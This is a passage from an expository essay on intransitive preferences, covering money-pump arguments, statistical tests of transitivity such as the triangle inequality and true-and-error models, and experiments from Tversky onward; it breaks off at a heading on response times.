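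Baumann replies that options have no value apart from comparisons. We can measure how much Fred wants the spaghetti only by comparing it with something else, and there is no further fact for his comparisons to get wrong. If that is right, Fred can care about a gap of $4 as such. But another of Baumann's examples makes this hard to accept. A man goes to buy a bathroom radio priced at 9.99. The salesperson offers a better one for 14.99, then one for 19.99, and the extra cost seems negligible each time. This goes on until the man is ready to pay 199.99 for a stereo and television system, but then he decides he would rather have the first radio. It seems more natural to say that he underestimated the small differences than that he was right about them all along.

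Baumann also has to accept some limits and costs. Nothing in his formula prevents a cycle that includes both a good option and a bad one, and such a cycle would mean preferring something bad to something good. He rules these out with a separate principle, so all the options in a rational cycle must be good, or all of them bad. He also gives up a simple rule about chance. Suppose a die decides Fred's lunch, with two numbers for each column, and he can choose between two plans:

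| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First plan | saltimbocca | spaghetti | pizza |
| Second plan | spaghetti | pizza | saltimbocca |

Whatever the die shows, Fred prefers what the first plan gives him, yet both plans offer the same three meals with the same chances. Baumann concludes that we need to modify the rule that a plan is better if it gives a better result in every case. (Regret theory has the same consequence.)

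### What if all three options are available?

One of the two arguments against Mr. S. in 1955 was that whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Baumann answers that he should just pick one. He has good reason to choose some job, but no job is the one he has most reason to choose, so rationality doesn't require him to choose any particular one.

The tenant in Davidson's 1985 dialogue takes the large house, because he prefers the small house to the large one only when the medium house isn't available.

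Davidson found this hard to refute because his objection assumed that a preference between two houses still holds when a third is available, and the tenant denies it. With three houses on offer, the tenant prefers neither of the others to the large one. His three answers about pairs don't contradict this, since each was about a situation with only two houses. Davidson could say that it is irrational to change one's preference between two options because a third has appeared, but this is a separate principle from transitivity and needs its own defence.

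It also has exceptions. In another of Sen's examples, which Baccelli and Mongin discuss, a person always takes the second-largest piece of cake to be polite. She takes the middle piece when there are three, and the smallest when the largest is gone. In a further example, someone would accept an invitation to tea but stays at home if the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because she learns something about the host from the offer. In each case the extra option changes what it means to choose one of the others. The tenant has only described what he does, unless he can also say what the medium house changes, which would let us understand why his preferences depend on the menu.

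The tenant and Fred also need different defences. Baumann thinks that preference is always between two options, and that people can judge which of three is best only by comparing them in pairs, but the tenant claims to judge this without comparing pairs.

Gustafsson argued in 2013 that the department head doesn't need a series of trades. He could offer Mr. S. all three jobs at once, and Mr. S. would have to choose one while preferring another. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, objects that if Mr. S. chooses only once, the job he takes is by definition the one he prefers, so a cycle can appear only over a series of choices. This assumes that a preference is just a choice. Piper attributes that view to Davidson and colleagues, but they treated choices as evidence of a disposition. If Mr. S. is disposed to choose c whenever only c and a are available, he still has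 that disposition when he accepts a from a list of three. Mr. S. and the tenant disagree about whether having that disposition amounts to preferring c at that moment.

### The money pump

The other argument from 1955 is that a cycle can cost Mr. S. money. The department head first offers him the assistant professorship, then offers, for a small fee, to swap it for a job he prefers.

| Step | Mr. S. gives up | Mr. S. gets | Total paid |
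| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | c, assistant professor | $0 |
| 1 | c and $25 | b, associate professor | $25 |
| 2 | b and $25 | a, full professor | $50 |
| 3 | a and $25 | c, assistant professor | $75 |

After the second payment, the department head calls Mr. S. back and reminds him that he would rather have c. The story ends there, but a third payment would complete a money pump, leaving Mr. S. back where he started and $75 poorer. The pump works only if each preference is worth at least the payment to him, though the payment could be less than $25.

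As it stands, the pump isn't very convincing, because Mr. S. could foresee where the trades lead. Suppose he knows that there will be exactly these three offers. At the third he would give up a for c, so accepting the second means ending up with c and having paid $75. He would rather keep b, so he refuses the second offer and ends up with b for $25, which he thinks is a fair price.

Gustafsson describes a pump that gets round this. Mr. S. now starts with a, the full professorship, and knows all the offers in advance:

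1. He can pay $25 to keep a, and the offers end.
2. If he refuses, he can swap a for b at no charge, and the offers end.
3. If he refuses that too, he can swap a for c at no charge.

He would take c at the third offer, since he prefers it to a. The second offer is therefore, in effect, a choice between b and c, and he would take b. That makes the first offer a choice between b and keeping a for $25. He prefers a even at that price, so he pays, although he could have kept a for nothing by refusing all three offers. Planning ahead doesn't protect him here, because it leads him to pay.

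Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) presented an earlier pump for people who plan ahead, but it needed the stronger assumption that the person trusts himself to choose sensibly later even if he has just done something foolish. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this assumption by making every sensible choice end the series, as it does above.

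### Why not refuse to trade?

Baumann says that a rational person would refuse to deal once he saw what was happening. Mr. S. would keep his job and his money if he turned down everything. But at the last offer he would have to turn down c in favor of a, even though he prefers c. The philosopher Edward McClennen thought Mr. S. could do this by making a plan and sticking to it. Frederick Schick suggested that Mr. S. could look back at his past choices, notice the pattern and stop.

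Gustafsson's argument assumes that only the options still available should affect a choice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, identifies this as the assumption that all his pumps depend on. Gustafsson defends it and denies that one can rationally avoid exploitation by sticking to a plan. Rabinowicz agreed that nobody can exploit a person who sticks to his plans, but thought that rationality doesn't require people to do so, because each action should be judged separately. But if sticking to a plan is rationally permissible, even if not required, Mr. S can have cyclic preferences and keep his $25 without doing anything irrational.

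However, if he keeps *a* when he could have *c*, he isn't acting on his preference for *c*. He avoids the money pump by following his plan even where it conflicts with part of the cycle.

Whether the tenant can avoid paying depends on which houses he counts as options. Suppose he starts with the large house, and the landlord makes him the same three offers, with the medium house in place of b and the small one in place of c. By the third offer, the medium house is no longer available. If he counts only the remaining houses, he prefers the small one to the large one, and by the same reasoning as Mr. S. he pays $25 at the start. If he still counts the medium house because it was offered earlier, he keeps the large one at the end. Knowing this, he can refuse every offer and pay nothing. So his defence works only if his preference still depends on a house he can no longer have, and he needs to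 explain why it would.

Mr. S. could similarly say that he doesn't mind paying $25 for a, but does mind paying when he could have had it for free, and would rather take b. Gustafsson answers with his own version of Broome's rule, under which we should treat two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks what Mr. S. could have had is no reason to value a job differently. The money pump therefore doesn't settle the argument about redescription, because it works only if that argument has already been answered.

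Even if the pump works, concluding that Mr. S. is irrational when no one is exploiting him requires a further step. Gustafsson assumes that if preferences would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, since being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. He doesn't claim that the pump's offers are likely, or that cyclic preferences harm people. Baumann replies that if a cycle is acceptable for other reasons, the pump shows at most that a person can be irrational through no fault of his own.

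So the money pump is good evidence that something is wrong with acting on a cycle one offer at a time, but it can't show which of Mr. S.'s three preferences is mistaken. If there is a mistake, it must be in what he thinks about rank and pay, and he would be just as wrong if he never met the department head.

### What should we ask the agent?

When someone says that an option changed between two comparisons, we can ask them to compare the two versions directly. Would Maurice rather stay at home having turned down Rome, or having turned down mountaineering? If he is indifferent, treating these as different options doesn't remove the cycle. If he prefers the first and explains why, he probably has a ranking of four options, and we can check it by asking about other things he might be afraid to do. We should ask the tenant the same kind of question about the medium house.

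Sometimes preferences seem cyclic because a person hasn't finished making up her mind. In *The Concept of a Genuine Preference* (a chapter in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, volume 2), Piper describes Gertrude, who likes chocolate ice cream for its sweetness, vanilla for its taste and coffee for its texture. Her preferences seem to go in a circle because she has never decided which of these qualities matters most. If she thinks about it and decides on sweetness, she should choose chocolate, and she never had a settled cycle to defend or condemn.

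For Fred and Mr. S., we should ask about the small steps. We could show Mr. S. all three salaries together and ask whether losing $500 twice is less bad than losing $1,000 once. He may say that he ignored $500 because it seemed small, and that he shouldn't have ignored it twice. In that case the cycle was a mistake, and he can correct it by giving more weight to $500 or less to $1,000. The man buying the radio would probably say something similar.

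But Mr. S. may think it over and insist that a gap of $1,000 matters to him in a way that two gaps of $500 don't. The bus ticket argument gives us a reason to doubt him, since nothing he could buy with the money would explain the difference. But if he cares about the gap itself, the argument doesn't prove him wrong, and he is best described as having cyclic preferences and standing by them. Kurt can't defend his cycle this way. If he can say only that the peach tastes better than the banana, which tastes better than the apple, which tastes better than the peach, he has made a mistake somewhere or isn't telling us what he tastes.

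## How can a real cycle be told from noise or from several orderings?

Mr. S. has a settled view about rank and pay, so he would give the same three answers every time. Most people's answers vary more when they are asked the same question again. Transitivity is a condition on preferences, but an experimenter observes only choices. A cycle in those choices could come from cyclic preferences, from mistakes, or from an agent who switches between several rankings.

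### Counting circular triads

Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, introduced a simple way to count cycles. A circular triad is a set of three options in which the agent picks each option exactly once. Suppose an agent compares every pair of n options once, and picks option i a total of aᵢ times. In any triad that isn't circular, one option beats both of the others. An option with aᵢ wins does this in aᵢ(aᵢ − 1)/2 triads, so the number of circular triads is

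d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ aᵢ(aᵢ − 1)/2.

Five options form 10 triads. If the agent has a ranking and makes no slips, the options win 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times, the sum is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, and d, the number of circular triads, is 0. If every option wins twice, d reaches its maximum of 5. An agent that answers at random will average 2.5, because each triad has a one in four chance of being circular.

Doing better than a coin flip is an easy test to pass, and the number of circular triads is also a poor measure of how far the answers are from a ranking. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine an agent that prefers higher numbers to lower ones and compares every pair of numbers from 0 to 101. A single mistake creates one circular triad if the agent picks 0 over 2, but 100 if it picks 0 over 101, because every number in between completes a cycle.

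Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, complained that Kendall and Babington Smith had given only reasons of simplicity and convenience for counting triads. He instead counted the fewest answers that would have to be reversed to get a ranking, which is one in both cases. Neither count shows whether an answer was a slip or what the agent meant, so the experimenter has to ask again to find out.

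### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Let p(A,B) be the probability that the agent picks A when offered A and B. Repeating the question gives an estimate of it. Researchers have often replaced transitivity with one of two conditions on these probabilities, both of which apply when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are at least ½:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** p(A,C) is also at least ½.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** p(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

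An agent with one ranking satisfies the weak condition if it errs less than half the time on every question, because its majority choices then match the ranking. That isn't enough for the strong condition, which holds if the agent gives each option a score, adds independent noise with the same distribution to every score, and picks the option with the higher total. The choice probability then depends only on the gap between two scores. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. The Bradley-Terry model and the simplest version of Thurstone's model both work this way.

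In Thurstone's more general model, some options have noisier scores than others. Suppose someone chooses between restaurants by imagining a meal at each. Meals at A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 on average, but A and B are reliable (each has a standard deviation of 0.5) and C is erratic (its standard deviation is 3). If the values are normally distributed and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

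p(A,B) = Φ(1/√(0.5² + 0.5²)) ≈ 0.92,
p(B,C) = Φ(1/√(0.5² + 3²)) ≈ 0.63,
p(A,C) = Φ(2/√(0.5² + 3²)) ≈ 0.74.

A beats C less often than it beats B, although C is worse on average, so the strong condition fails. The weak condition still holds, as it always does in this model. (So does an intermediate condition, that p(A,C) is at least as large as the smaller of the other two.)

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives a simpler counterexample to the strong condition. Someone torn between trips to Rome and Paris picks each half the time. They would always take Rome plus $1 over Rome, but the extra dollar doesn't help them choose between the cities, so they still pick Paris over Rome plus $1 half the time. The strong condition requires them to pick Rome plus $1 every time. Nothing about this person suggests a cycle, so a violation of the strong condition is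 very weak evidence of one.

A violation of the weak condition looks more serious, because the agent's majority choices then form a cycle. In 1969, Tversky treated such a violation as evidence of intransitive preferences, and many researchers followed him.

### An adviser with three rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues use an example to show what is wrong with this inference. A student called Jim meets his adviser on campus three times a week, and each time he offers her a choice between two of three places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She always picks the one closer to where she has been teaching.

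| Day | Her ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, teaching near A | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday, teaching near B | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday, teaching near C | C, A, B | A | C | C |

If Jim offers each pair equally often on each day, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. This violates the weak condition, even though her ranking is transitive on any given day. Her choices come from a *mixture of orderings*, and the arithmetic is the same as for the three directors who voted on a factory site.

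Whether Jim sees a cycle depends on when he asks. He will never see one if he asks all three questions on the same day. If he picks a day at random for each question, her answers form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27, and the reverse cycle with probability (1/3)³, or 1/27, for a total of one third. If he always asks about A and B on Mondays, B and C on Wednesdays, and C and A on Fridays, he will get the same cycle every week. Repeating the questions is therefore not enough to tell a real cycle from several orderings, and an experimenter should also vary their order.

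### The triangle inequality

A mixture of orderings can't produce just any choice probabilities. For any three options it must satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1.

The inequality holds for any single ranking, for which each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. If the ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C, so the left-hand side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the left-hand side is at most 1. The inequality also holds for a mixture, because its choice probabilities are weighted averages over its rankings, and an average of numbers that are at most 1 is also at most 1.

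For Jim's adviser the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she just meets the condition. An agent that picked A over B, B over C, and C over A each 70% of the time would have a sum of 1.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

Neither the triangle inequality nor the weak condition implies the other. Another student, Bob, has an adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The adviser's majority choices form a ranking, so they meet the weak condition, but they violate the triangle inequality because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1. To be a mixture of orderings, the adviser's choices would have to favor A over C at least 80% of the time.

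According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010), a mixture of rankings of up to five options can produce a set of choice probabilities exactly when every triangle inequality holds. With six or more options, the inequalities are necessary but not sufficient. Satisfying them is more informative with five options than with three. If every combination of choice probabilities were equally likely, the chance of satisfying the inequalities would be 67% with three options but only 5% with five.

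An experimenter can observe how often an agent picks each option, but not the underlying probabilities. Jim's adviser is exactly at the limit, so her observed choices would exceed it about half the time by chance. The weak condition has a similar problem when an agent is indifferent and chooses by tossing a fair coin. If it answers each of three questions 21 times, its majority choices form a cycle a quarter of the time, the same rate as if it had answered each question once. A proper test therefore has to check whether a violation is larger than chance would explain. Regenwetter and colleagues developed such a test for the triangle inequalities, and most of the human data they tested passed.

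Forced choice can cause even a large violation of transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B but has no view about C might always pick B over C and C over A because of where the options appear on the screen. Their choices would then form a perfect cycle, though only the choice of A over B reflects a preference.

### What choice frequencies leave out

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agreed that the weak condition was a bad test of transitivity, but thought the triangle inequality had the same fault. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), Birnbaum compares two imaginary agents that each answer the three questions once per round for 100 rounds.

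| Answers in a round | Agent with three rankings | Agent with two cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **Total choices of A over B** | 66 | 66 |
| **Total choices of B over C** | 67 | 66 |
| **Total choices of C over A** | 67 | 66 |

One agent's answers are transitive in every round and the other's are cyclic in every round, but their totals are almost the same, and both agents satisfy the triangle inequality. A researcher who kept only the totals could not tell the agents apart.

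Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, describes an even more misleading case, in which a third of people have one cycle, a third have the reverse cycle, and a third have the ranking A, B, C. The group picks A over B, B over C, and A over C two thirds of the time each. These rates satisfy the weak condition, the strong condition and the triangle inequality, even though two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences.

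The triangle inequality can also fail when nobody has a cycle. Suppose an agent always ranks A above B and B above C, but errs 10% of the time when comparing A with B or B with C, and 30% of the time when comparing A with C. Its choice probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the same as those of Bob's adviser, who may just find the last comparison confusing.

This agent's slips also produce one direction of the cycle far more often than the other. It picks A over B, B over C, and C over A in about 24% of rounds (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3), but gives the reverse cycle in less than 1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7). An excess of one direction therefore doesn't prove that a cycle is real, though some researchers have argued that it does because slips should produce both directions equally often.

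### Asking each question twice

Birnbaum's solution is to measure the slips directly. In a *true-and-error model*, the agent answers each question twice in a short session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that its preferences stay the same during the session and that its slips are independent of each other. Two different answers to the same question must then include exactly one slip. If the error rate for the question is e, this happens with probability

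2e(1 − e).

If 18% of repeated questions get different answers, the error rate is 10%, and if 32% do, it is 20%.

The pairs that agree show what people prefer. If a fraction q of them prefer A to B, the probability that someone picks A both times is

q(1 − e)² + (1 − q)e².

*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) gives an example in which people choose between A and B twice, with an error rate of 20%. If 34% of people pick A both times, half of all the people prefer A. If only 4% do, nobody prefers A, because 4% would pick it twice by mistake.

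Three questions have eight possible sets of answers, so asking them twice gives 64 combinations. The researcher fits a model that estimates three error rates and how common each of the eight preference patterns is, then refits it with no cyclic preferences allowed. If the first model fits well and the second fits much worse, this is evidence of real cycles.

The agent that answers the last question wrongly 30% of the time would give the same cycle in both halves of about 6% of sessions. An agent that really had this cycle, with the same error rates, would do so in about 32% of sessions. The two agents in the table also look very different, because one repeats its rankings and the other repeats its cycles.

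Davidson was inclined to call his subjects' odd choices slips because their pooled choices were consistent. Birnbaum's method doesn't rely on consistency between different pairs, so it can identify cycles that aren't slips. But it detects only errors that vary when a question is repeated. If someone misreads a question the same way both times, the method counts the misreading as a preference. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, the estimated error rate will be too low.

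### Do people draw a new ranking for every question?

Birnbaum disagrees with Regenwetter's group about what stays the same from one question to the next. In the model Regenwetter's group tested, an agent draws a new ranking for every question and always answers according to it. The group put other gambles between the test questions to make people less likely to remember their earlier answers.

If each answer comes from a fresh draw, two sets of answers given close together should be no more alike than two sets given far apart. In Regenwetter and colleagues' data, Birnbaum found that sets given closer together were more alike for 15 of the 18 participants. He later developed formal tests of independence. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected that nobody knew how often these tests gave false alarms and that the tests' results did not replicate within participants. Birnbaum rejects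 these objections.

Regenwetter's group also argued, in a paper that Guo (2018) reprints in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*, that analysing whole rounds of answers can make cyclic preferences look transitive. An agent could have only cyclic preferences but reverse their direction before the last question of every round. It would pick A over B and B over C, then reverse and pick A over C. In the next round it would pick B over A and C over B, then reverse again and pick C over A. A researcher would see a perfect ranking in every round, first A, B, C and then C, B, A. Asking each question twice per session makes this less likely, since a reversal before the last question would leave five of the six answers from the same cycle.

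A more practical objection to analyzing full sets of answers is how much data it requires. Five options form ten pairs, which have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Regenwetter's group calculated that observing each set an average of 25 times would take 256,000 choices, while estimating the ten choice probabilities equally well would take 250. Using only choice frequencies makes it possible to test more options, but it discards the information that Birnbaum's examples depend on.

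Some cases would remain unsettled even with unlimited data. Suppose Jim picks a day at random for each question, so that his adviser's answers are independent. Compare her with someone who always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but mistakenly gives the opposite answer to each question a third of the time. Both pick A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 2/3, independently each time, so any sequence of answers is as likely to come from one as from the other. Both would count as transitive under Regenwetter and colleagues' model but as cyclic under Birnbaum's.

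This is a small example of the general problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, and solving it takes information from outside the choices. Knowing where the adviser teaches would be enough. Without that, Jim could ask her all three questions on the same day. She would give a ranking, while the other person would still give a cycle about a third of the time. An error rate of one in three would also be surprising if the questions were easy.

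A real cycle is much easier to identify when the answers are consistent. If Mr. S. gives the same three answers in twenty rounds, with the questions in a different order each time, his error rate is close to zero and his triangle sum is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. He produces his cycle in every round, but an agent that draws a new ranking for every question can produce any particular cycle in at most 8/27 of rounds on average, as Rubinstein and Segal (2012) prove in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*. Jim's adviser reaches that maximum.

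### Few cycles don't prove a ranking

A small number of cycles doesn't show that an agent has a fixed ranking, as Rubinstein and Segal point out about their own results. They consider someone who compares two lotteries by sampling one outcome from each and choosing the lottery with the better outcome. This person draws new samples for every comparison and never forms a ranking, yet the probability that their pairwise choices among three lotteries form a cycle, in either direction, is at most 8/27.

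The rate can be much lower if the person remembers the latest sample. Suppose they compare A with B, reuse B's outcome to compare B with C, and reuse C's outcome to compare C with A, but have forgotten A's first outcome and sample A again. If all three lotteries offer the same continuous range of prizes with the same chances, all 24 possible orders of the four outcomes are equally likely. Only two of these produce a cycle: the first A above B above C above the second A, and the reverse. So the person's answers form a cycle one time in 12.

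Random answers would give three times as many cycles. A researcher who relied on that benchmark might conclude that this person had a ranking and made occasional mistakes, even though the lotteries are identical. Repeating the questions would show that there is no ranking, because the person would pick A over B only half the time.

The table sets out what a researcher can conclude from each test, after allowing for luck.

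| Test | What it can rule out | What it can't distinguish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circular triads, each pair asked once | Any circular triad rules out a single ranking with no slips | A real cycle from a slip, or a fixed ranking from a random procedure that produces few cycles |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | A violation rules out scores with equal, independent noise, including the Bradley-Terry model | A real cycle from unequal noise, or from a choice like Rome and Paris |
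| Weak stochastic transitivity | A violation rules out a single ranking with error rates below one half | A real cycle from a mixture of orderings |
| Triangle inequality | A violation rules out a mixture of orderings with no slips | If violated, a real cycle from a ranking with unequal error rates; if satisfied, several rankings from several cycles |
| True-and-error model, each pair asked twice per session | A much worse fit without cycles rules out rankings that stay fixed within a session, with independent slips | A real cycle from a repeated misreading, or from a new ranking for every question |

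## Do people have cyclic preferences?

By the late 1960s, at least seven experiments had tested whether people's preferences were transitive, and none had found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky thought this was because of the options used. He argued that a cycle is unlikely to show up unless the experimenter has a theory of how one might arise and chooses the options to fit it.

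### Five gambles

Tversky used these five gambles, each of which paid nothing if it lost:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed each prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so people could easily see a difference of 25 cents but not one of 1/24 of a circle. He expected some people to take the bigger prize when the probabilities were close, but the likelier win when they were far apart. Someone who follows this rule, which he called a *lexicographic semiorder*, prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but prefers e to a.

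To find such people, he invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a first session, where they made each of five choices three times. Eight of them mostly took the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and mostly took e over a. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

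Six of the eight subjects had cyclic majority choices, all in the direction Tversky had predicted. By his test, five of the six significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. The first subject, for example, chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. In Davidson's experiment with Carlsmith, pooling each person's choices removed almost all the cycles, but here cycles remained.

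In an interview, one subject described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had imagined it. When Tversky asked whether the rule could lead to intransitive choices, the subject said he didn't think so, but wasn't sure.

Tversky then repeated the experiment with college applicants in place of gambles. He gave 36 undergraduates each applicant's percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill, and told them that intellect mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen of them mostly went by intellect when two applicants differed greatly in it, and by the other two qualities when the gap was small. Tversky estimated how big a gap each of the 15 needed to go by intellect, and gave them five new applicants with some gaps above that size and some below. In their new choices, 31% of the sets of three applicants formed cycles, compared with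 the 20% expected from the best-fitting transitive model.

None of these students had noticed their cycles. One, on seeing his own, said that he must have made a mistake somewhere, but when Tversky explained the rule to him, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky wanted to show that reliable cycles were possible, and he didn't claim they were common. The cycles also depended on the details of the gambles. When he tested 36 new students on three sets of gambles in a single session, 13 met his screening criterion on the original set, six on a set with bigger steps in probability, and eight on a set with smaller steps in prize money.

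### How many of the eight had cycles?

In 1985, the mathematical psychologists Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistics. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and his way of calculating significance isn't valid for such hypotheses. With a corrected test, only one of the eight subjects significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that cited Tversky as having shown violations of transitivity or of rational choice, and fewer than ten that acknowledged the correction.

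Researchers have since reanalysed the same eight people's choices several times. Regenwetter's group tested whether a mixture of orderings could explain them, and rejected this for one person, with a borderline result for a second. But Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, used more accurate methods than Iverson and Falmagne had, and found that three of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity. They also report a Bayesian analysis by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), which found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of the eight and against a mixture of orderings for three.

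The first subject shows how the same choices can lead to different verdicts. In a mixture of orderings, no triangle sum can be more than 1. His largest is 1.15, for example for a, d and e:

p(a,d) + p(d,e) − p(a,e) = 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15.

With only 20 choices per pair, each of these figures could easily be off by 0.1. Regenwetter's group calculated a p-value of 0.34 for his choices, which is too high to reject a mixture of orderings. A mixture could have produced them, but only if it was one of the few that come close to breaking the rule. The Bayesian analysis measures how well a hypothesis predicts the data on average, across all the choice probabilities it allows. Because few mixtures predict choices like his, mixtures did about ten times worse than a hypothesis that allows any choice probabilities.

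### What happens without screening?

Regenwetter and colleagues ran a new version of the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, whom they didn't screen. Each student made 20 choices between every two gambles in three sets:

- Tversky's gambles, with prizes of $22.40 to $28 to allow for inflation
- five gambles for money, all with average winnings of $8.80
- five gambles for prizes such as 15 sandwiches or 40 film rentals

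For 17 of the 18 students, the researchers couldn't reject a mixture of orderings on any set. Student 16's choices violated the mixture model significantly on both sets of money gambles. Regenwetter's group note that two violations in 54 tests is no more than they would expect by chance. But both violations came from the same person and were significant at the 1% level. If false alarms that strong were independent and happened 1% of the time, the chance of any of the 18 students having two would be about half a percent. Student 16 probably wasn't using a mixture of orderings, though a ranking with very uneven error rates could also explain the result.

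Passing this test doesn't show that the other 17 had rankings. The researchers also divided each student's choices into 20 rounds and counted circular triads. Each student had 200 triads in each set of gambles, so a student who tossed a coin for every choice would average 50 circular ones. Two students had 51 and 55 on the second set, and both passed the test. The gambles in that set all had the same average winnings, so students may not have cared much which they got. Across all 18 students, about 11% of triads were circular for the money gambles, compared with 3% for the sandwiches and films.

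Regenwetter's group also reanalysed data from more than 20 earlier studies. In most of these, researchers had pooled the choices of many people, which gave 107 sets of data. Only four violated the triangle inequality significantly, again about what chance would produce. But pooling can hide cycles, as in Birnbaum's example of a group with two opposite cycles, so this is weaker evidence for transitivity than it seems.

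Birnbaum and his colleagues looked instead at whether individuals repeated the same cycle. Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested Tversky's cycle again because his analysis hadn't allowed each person to have a different ranking. Birnbaum (2010) later found that very few people showed the cycles that the *priority heuristic*, a more recent version of Tversky's rule, predicts. Birnbaum and Bahra then gave 136 people several sets of gambles with some values in common, so that someone who ignored small differences in one set should also ignore them in another. Only one person had cycles in two sets that a single rule of this kind could explain.

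### Weighing small differences

Birnbaum also found that few people's choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder. This counts against Tversky's explanation of the cycles, but people could still have cyclic preferences for another reason. They might weigh every difference in probability against the difference in prize money, and give more weight to probability as the gambles get further apart. When the psychologist Henry Montgomery replicated Tversky's experiment, one person said aloud that the drop in the chance of winning didn't match the rise in the payoff, which sounds more like weighing the two differences than ignoring one of them.

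In 2020, Ranyard and colleagues turned this idea into a simple version of Tversky's additive difference model. Let d be the number of steps between two gambles, from 1 for neighbours to 4 for a and e. The strength of a person's preference for the bigger prize is

a₀ + a₁d,

and the probability of choosing the bigger prize follows from this by the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the line crosses zero somewhere between one step and four, the person's preferences are cyclic. For Tversky's first subject, the best-fitting line is 2.52 − 0.98d, which crosses zero between two steps and three.

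| Steps apart | Chose the bigger prize | Model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |

His choices change gradually, whereas a threshold would have produced a sudden drop. The choices of the subject who described Tversky's rule in his interview also change gradually.

In the 2024 paper, Ranyard and colleagues compared this model with a threshold model and several transitive ones, using Tversky's data and four replications. The table shows how many people's choices were best described by a cyclic model of either kind. Where there are two numbers, the first comes from significance tests and the second from a Bayesian analysis.

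| Experiment | People tested | Screened for cycles? | Best described by a cyclic model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tversky | 8 | Yes | 6 |
| Montgomery (1977) | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | 18 | No | 4 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) | 29 | No | 9 or 11 |
| Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) | 30 | No | 11 or 16 |

In the three experiments that didn't screen participants, 24 or 31 of the 77 (31% or 40%) had cyclic preferences by this standard. The gradual model described most of them better than the threshold model did.

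A cyclic model can fit someone best even if their preferences are transitive. For 15 of the 41 people in the Bayesian count, the fitted choice probabilities satisfied the triangle inequality, so a mixture of orderings might have produced them. The other 26 people's fitted probabilities violated both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. These are harder to reconcile with transitive preferences, though a mixture of orderings with slips might still have produced them. Nineteen of the 26 were in the experiments without screening, where they made up about a quarter of the participants.

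The best evidence that these patterns are more than noise is that they were predictable. In four of the experiments, Ranyard's group could use one set of a person's choices to predict whether another set would be cyclic. A cyclic model was the best description of 19 or 20 of the 29 people for whom they predicted cycles, but of only four or five of the 31 for whom they didn't. The predictions worked well for Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's participants, whose choices under time pressure predicted their choices without it, but badly for Regenwetter's students, for whom only two of six were correct.

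### Can response times settle it?

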